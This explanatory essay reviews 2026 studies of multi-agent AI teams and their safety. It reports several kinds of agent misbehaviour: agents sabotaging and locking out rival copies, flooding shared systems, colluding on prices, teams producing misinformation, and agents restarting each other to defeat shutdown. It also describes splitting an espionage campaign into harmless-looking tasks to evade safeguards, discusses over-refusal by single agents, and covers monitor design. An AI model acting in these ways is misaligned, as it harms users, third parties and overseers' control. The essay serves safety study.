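Another run shows how hard it can be to tell a lapse in values from a programming error. The team's documentation said that the system should minimise misinformation, but its code gave higher priority to articles that were more likely to be false. As a result, 88% of the system's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent. The code has the same kind of fault as the uHelp measure that rewarded members for asking more than they offered. The paper attributes the error in the code to the division of labour, because one agent wrote the documentation and another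 wrote the code. A single careless programmer could have made the same mistake, but would have been more likely to notice it.

### Refusals, scoring and other models

Single agents often refused a consultancy task or changed it into a different one, and refusals score very well on ethics. With Opus 4.1, the gap in ethics was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale, and it was still 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. Most of the gap therefore comes from proposals that addressed the client's request.

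The averages also imply that single agents refused in more than half of the runs. Compliant proposals averaged 5.75 on ethics and refusals averaged 6.86. The two gaps imply an overall average of about 6.4 for single agents, which is closer to the refusals' average. The refusals matter more for the business scores, because the single agent's refusal in the loan task scored 2 out of 7 for business. The teams' apparent advantage in effectiveness may therefore exist largely because they did what the client asked.

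Some of the conflict between profit and ethics also comes from the scoring. A proposal's business score depends on whether it cuts costs and raises revenue as much as possible, and it loses points for turning to a "more generic or ethical problem". The tasks cover situations in which real companies had found misconduct profitable. This makes them a reasonable place to look for failures, but they can't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.

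Human ratings of 74 of the proposals agreed with the main result. On the same scale of 0 to 1, people gave the single agent's proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38. Language models scored the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42 on average, a larger gap. Each proposal had only one human rater, and the raters were paid members of the public, not specialists in ethics.

The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent, the gap between the single agent and the team almost closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both behaved better than with Opus 4.1, but the gap stayed the same. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini were often less effective than the single agent because they failed to send emails in the right format. For Sonnet 4, another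 Claude model, the main text reports large gaps, but the appendix reports similar business scores for teams and single agents unless the prompts told them to ignore ethics.

In a sample of 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the strongest influence on ethics was the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore it. Team structure, which ranged from flat groups to hierarchies, had less influence.

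An earlier workshop version was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The current title replaces "Are" with "can be", which fits the evidence better. All the models in the study are now at least a generation old, and the change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 shows how quickly a result like this can become outdated.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

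Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of agents with conflicting instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out, and in some, all but one gave up.

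The agents could also agree to a truce, in which they typically removed the hostile code, explained their instructions to one another, and asked a person to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

However, a truce could come late. Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview often locked out their rivals first and restored access later. A more capable agent can do more damage before a truce, and on a live system some of that damage might be permanent.

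A truce may also fail to give the users what they want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest ended the conflict efficiently, but none of the three users had agreed to be bound by it. If one of them needed another language for reasons the agents didn't know, the winning program would not have met that need.

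The agents in this test had conflicting instructions, but they were copies of one model and presumably had much the same values. Those shared values did not determine which instruction should prevail. Recognising that the others were also following instructions helped the agents.

### Shared resources, prices and contracts

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which agents shared a computer system that could process only a limited number of jobs. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and each sent requests up to 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Each agent had a reason to send more requests as long as the others did, and together they made the system nearly useless.

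Anthropic attributes part of the problem to the agents' similarity. Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, so if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too. When 30 agents started a programming project together, 18 of them chose the same name for a new branch of the code.

In principle, similarity could help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that are certain to make the same choice can only get 6 each by cooperating or 3 each by defecting, so they should cooperate. But in Anthropic's repeated version, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

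Language-model agents cooperated much more readily at other people's expense. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents the role of sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. This resembles the earlier example of two companies that keep their prices high, except that nobody had designed these agents to care about each other.

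An agent's values can affect how it shares resources within a group. *Human Values Matter* (2026) compares simulated communities of language-model agents given different values. In a community given the value of benevolence, for example, two agents exchange gifts to strengthen their bond while making sure they can still cover their daily needs.

Rules can help agents cooperate when their values don't lead them to. *CoopEval*, a 2026 paper, found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they play only once. It compared four rules that might change this: repeating the game, keeping reputations, letting agents delegate their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best with capable models.

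The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why contracts and mediators are so effective. Suppose α and β sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other 4 points. If β cooperates, α gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If β defects, α gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, because the penalties cancel when both defect. So α does best by cooperating, whatever β does. A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defecting on behalf of one that delegates alone. If β delegates, α gets 6 by delegating too and at most 3 by playing for itself. If β plays for itself, α does at least as well by delegating as by playing for itself.

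Repeated interaction is less dependable. According to *CoopEval*, the cooperation it produces deteriorates drastically when agents keep changing partners. A strategy like tit-for-tat can reward or punish an agent only if the same two agents meet again. This seriously limits its use in an online marketplace, where an agent may deal with thousands of strangers once each. Contracts don't require repeated meetings, but someone has to enforce them.

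### Splitting the difference with an expert

In many teams, the agents agree on the goal and differ only in what they know. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams make use of their best-informed member. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one problem, the agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon, and their score depended on how far each item was from its place in NASA's ranking.

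When one agent had the information behind NASA's ranking, the team's error was 79% larger than that agent's own error. Telling the team who the expert was made no real difference (82%). In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent proposed moving it to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon task and one of the two others, teams did worse the more their members proposed compromises, and better the more they deferred to the expert.

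A simple average shows why larger teams had more trouble. If the expert ranks an item correctly and every other agent places it four ranks too low, the average is wrong by 2 ranks with two agents, 3 with four, and 3.5 with eight. Averaging also reduces the effect of a saboteur. If one agent is wrong by eight ranks and the others are right, the average is wrong by 2 ranks in a team of four and 1 in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues did find that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking had little effect.

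They also tested teams of different models on sets of difficult exam-style questions, and here the paper overstates its result. It says that teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew who the expert was. These percentages come from teams that did not know. They also compare the team with an imaginary member who answers correctly whenever anyone on the team does. The paper's own figures show a better result for teams that did know:

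| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert known | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that knew which member was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five question sets. Knowing the expert helped considerably, but the teams still got many questions wrong when one of their members had the right answer. Each set had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

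Newer models may also be better at using what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to just one member each favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

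An agent that alone notices an ethical problem is in much the same position as the expert. If its colleagues treat its objection as one opinion among several, they may settle on a mildly harmful plan or a harmful plan with caveats, as the consultants did. James Zou, who worked on the expert study, told Science News in *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that the agents are "trying to be too agreeable". Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful causes this, but they did not compare the models with versions without such training.

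### Why aligned members don't guarantee an aligned group

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and Anderson cites a proof that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible. Suppose each of three agents stops when a person tells it to, but also restarts any other agent that has stopped. Someone who stops them one at a time will never stop the group, even though each agent obeys.

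Some properties of individual agents carry over to the team. If no member ever deletes a file, the team never does either, because the team can delete a file only if a member does. This reasoning doesn't work for a limit on a total. If ten agents may each spend up to $1,000 without permission, the team can spend $10,000 while every member stays within its limit.

Many ethical standards, like the spending limit, depend on what the agents do together. Finding the postcodes where a bank earns most, calculating the revenue from refinancing and writing an advertisement can each be innocent but cause harm in combination, and an agent that sees only one part may see no reason to object. Anderson describes a group of hackers who deliberately exploited this by using Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to separate Claude agents.

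Agents can also change one another's opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated how opinions spread and found that conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. Like mutual defection, such a state persists even though the agents wouldn't have chosen it at the start, but they reach it by conforming to the majority rather than by protecting their payoffs.

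*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or reverse a preference. When agents had to agree on either "her" or "his", for example, populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of two others on "his", according to City St George's, University of London. Individual agents of all four models had started with almost no preference. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) introduced a test to trace how such changes spread. The test alters the values one agent expresses and measures the effect on the others, using 56 values from Schwartz's survey.

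In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company's systems, which made these concerns less hypothetical.

The argument shows that a group can lose its members' alignment, but not that this usually happens. With Opus 4.5, alignment largely survived in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings. A group can even be safer than its members, for example when compromise weakens a saboteur's influence. The loss isn't unique to language models, since agents that value only equality can settle on mutual defection. But with language models, a designer can't check the outcome by putting the agents' values into a formula, and has to run the team.

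### What designers can do

The transcripts of the consultancy suggest that the instructions for every role should include the group's values as well as the task. In the news project, the limit on misinformation was in the project manager's document, but the coding agents worked from tickets and could miss anything the manager left out. Repeating the limit in each ticket would take very little effort.

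None of these studies tested this remedy. The nearest evidence comes from the 90 consultancies, where teams had better ethics scores when fewer agents had prompts that told them to ignore ethics. This shows that prompts can lower a team's ethics score, but adding a reminder to an ordinary prompt might have a much smaller effect. In another Anthropic experiment, where teams built a computer game, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference to the result.

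A second measure is to let an objection stop a decision. At the consultancy, an agent that objected could only withdraw, and the others finished the proposal without it. The effect of a rule for objections can be large even if no agent's values change. Suppose five agents review a plan independently, and each objects to a harmful plan 60% of the time and to a harmless one 5% of the time:

| What stops the plan | Harmful plans stopped | Harmless plans stopped |
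|---|---|---|
| All five object | 8% | almost none |
| A majority objects | 68% | 0.1% |
| Any one objects | 99% | 23% |

A single agent would stop 60% of harmful plans. A team would stop far fewer if every member had to object, and far more if one objection were enough. But one objection would also stop nearly a quarter of harmless plans, so a person would have to review objections quickly or the team would get little done.

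These figures assume that the reviewers' judgments are independent, which isn't true of copies of one model. If all five reviewers always react the same way, every rule stops 60% of harmful plans, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Anderson recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in the group, ideally one from a different family.

The reviewer also needs to see the whole plan and have a reason to look for problems. The software team already had reviewers, but they approved code that contradicted the project's aims. Shen and colleagues say they found that simple reviews don't close the gap, but they give no figures for such a test. They leave monitor agents and limits on the whole organisation to future work. Zou's virtual laboratory includes an agent whose only job is to find mistakes in the other agents' work. Science News reports that the laboratory designed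 proteins to target variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, and that two of the proteins looked promising in simple laboratory tests, but the report doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

Teams still need such checks when one agent manages the others. The same Science News article describes a Google DeepMind study that found teams work better when one agent delegates and manages the work. But in the consultancy, hierarchies scored slightly lower than flat groups on both business and ethics. A manager may divide a task well and still leave out the ethical limits.

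Contracts and mediators have the strongest experimental support among the measures here, although only in games with known payoffs. They serve the agents that make the agreement, not necessarily anyone else, so a designer has to restrict what agents may agree on. For example, sellers that could sign binding contracts would find it even easier to keep their prices high.

The remaining measure is to evaluate the whole team before using it. Shen and colleagues' design is a practical model because it compares one agent's results with the team's on the same task. According to Anderson, developers' published safety reports still contain hardly any tests with several agents. The tests should also use a team of the size that will be deployed. The effects of interaction don't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a customer's team of forty may behave differently from a team of four that passed.
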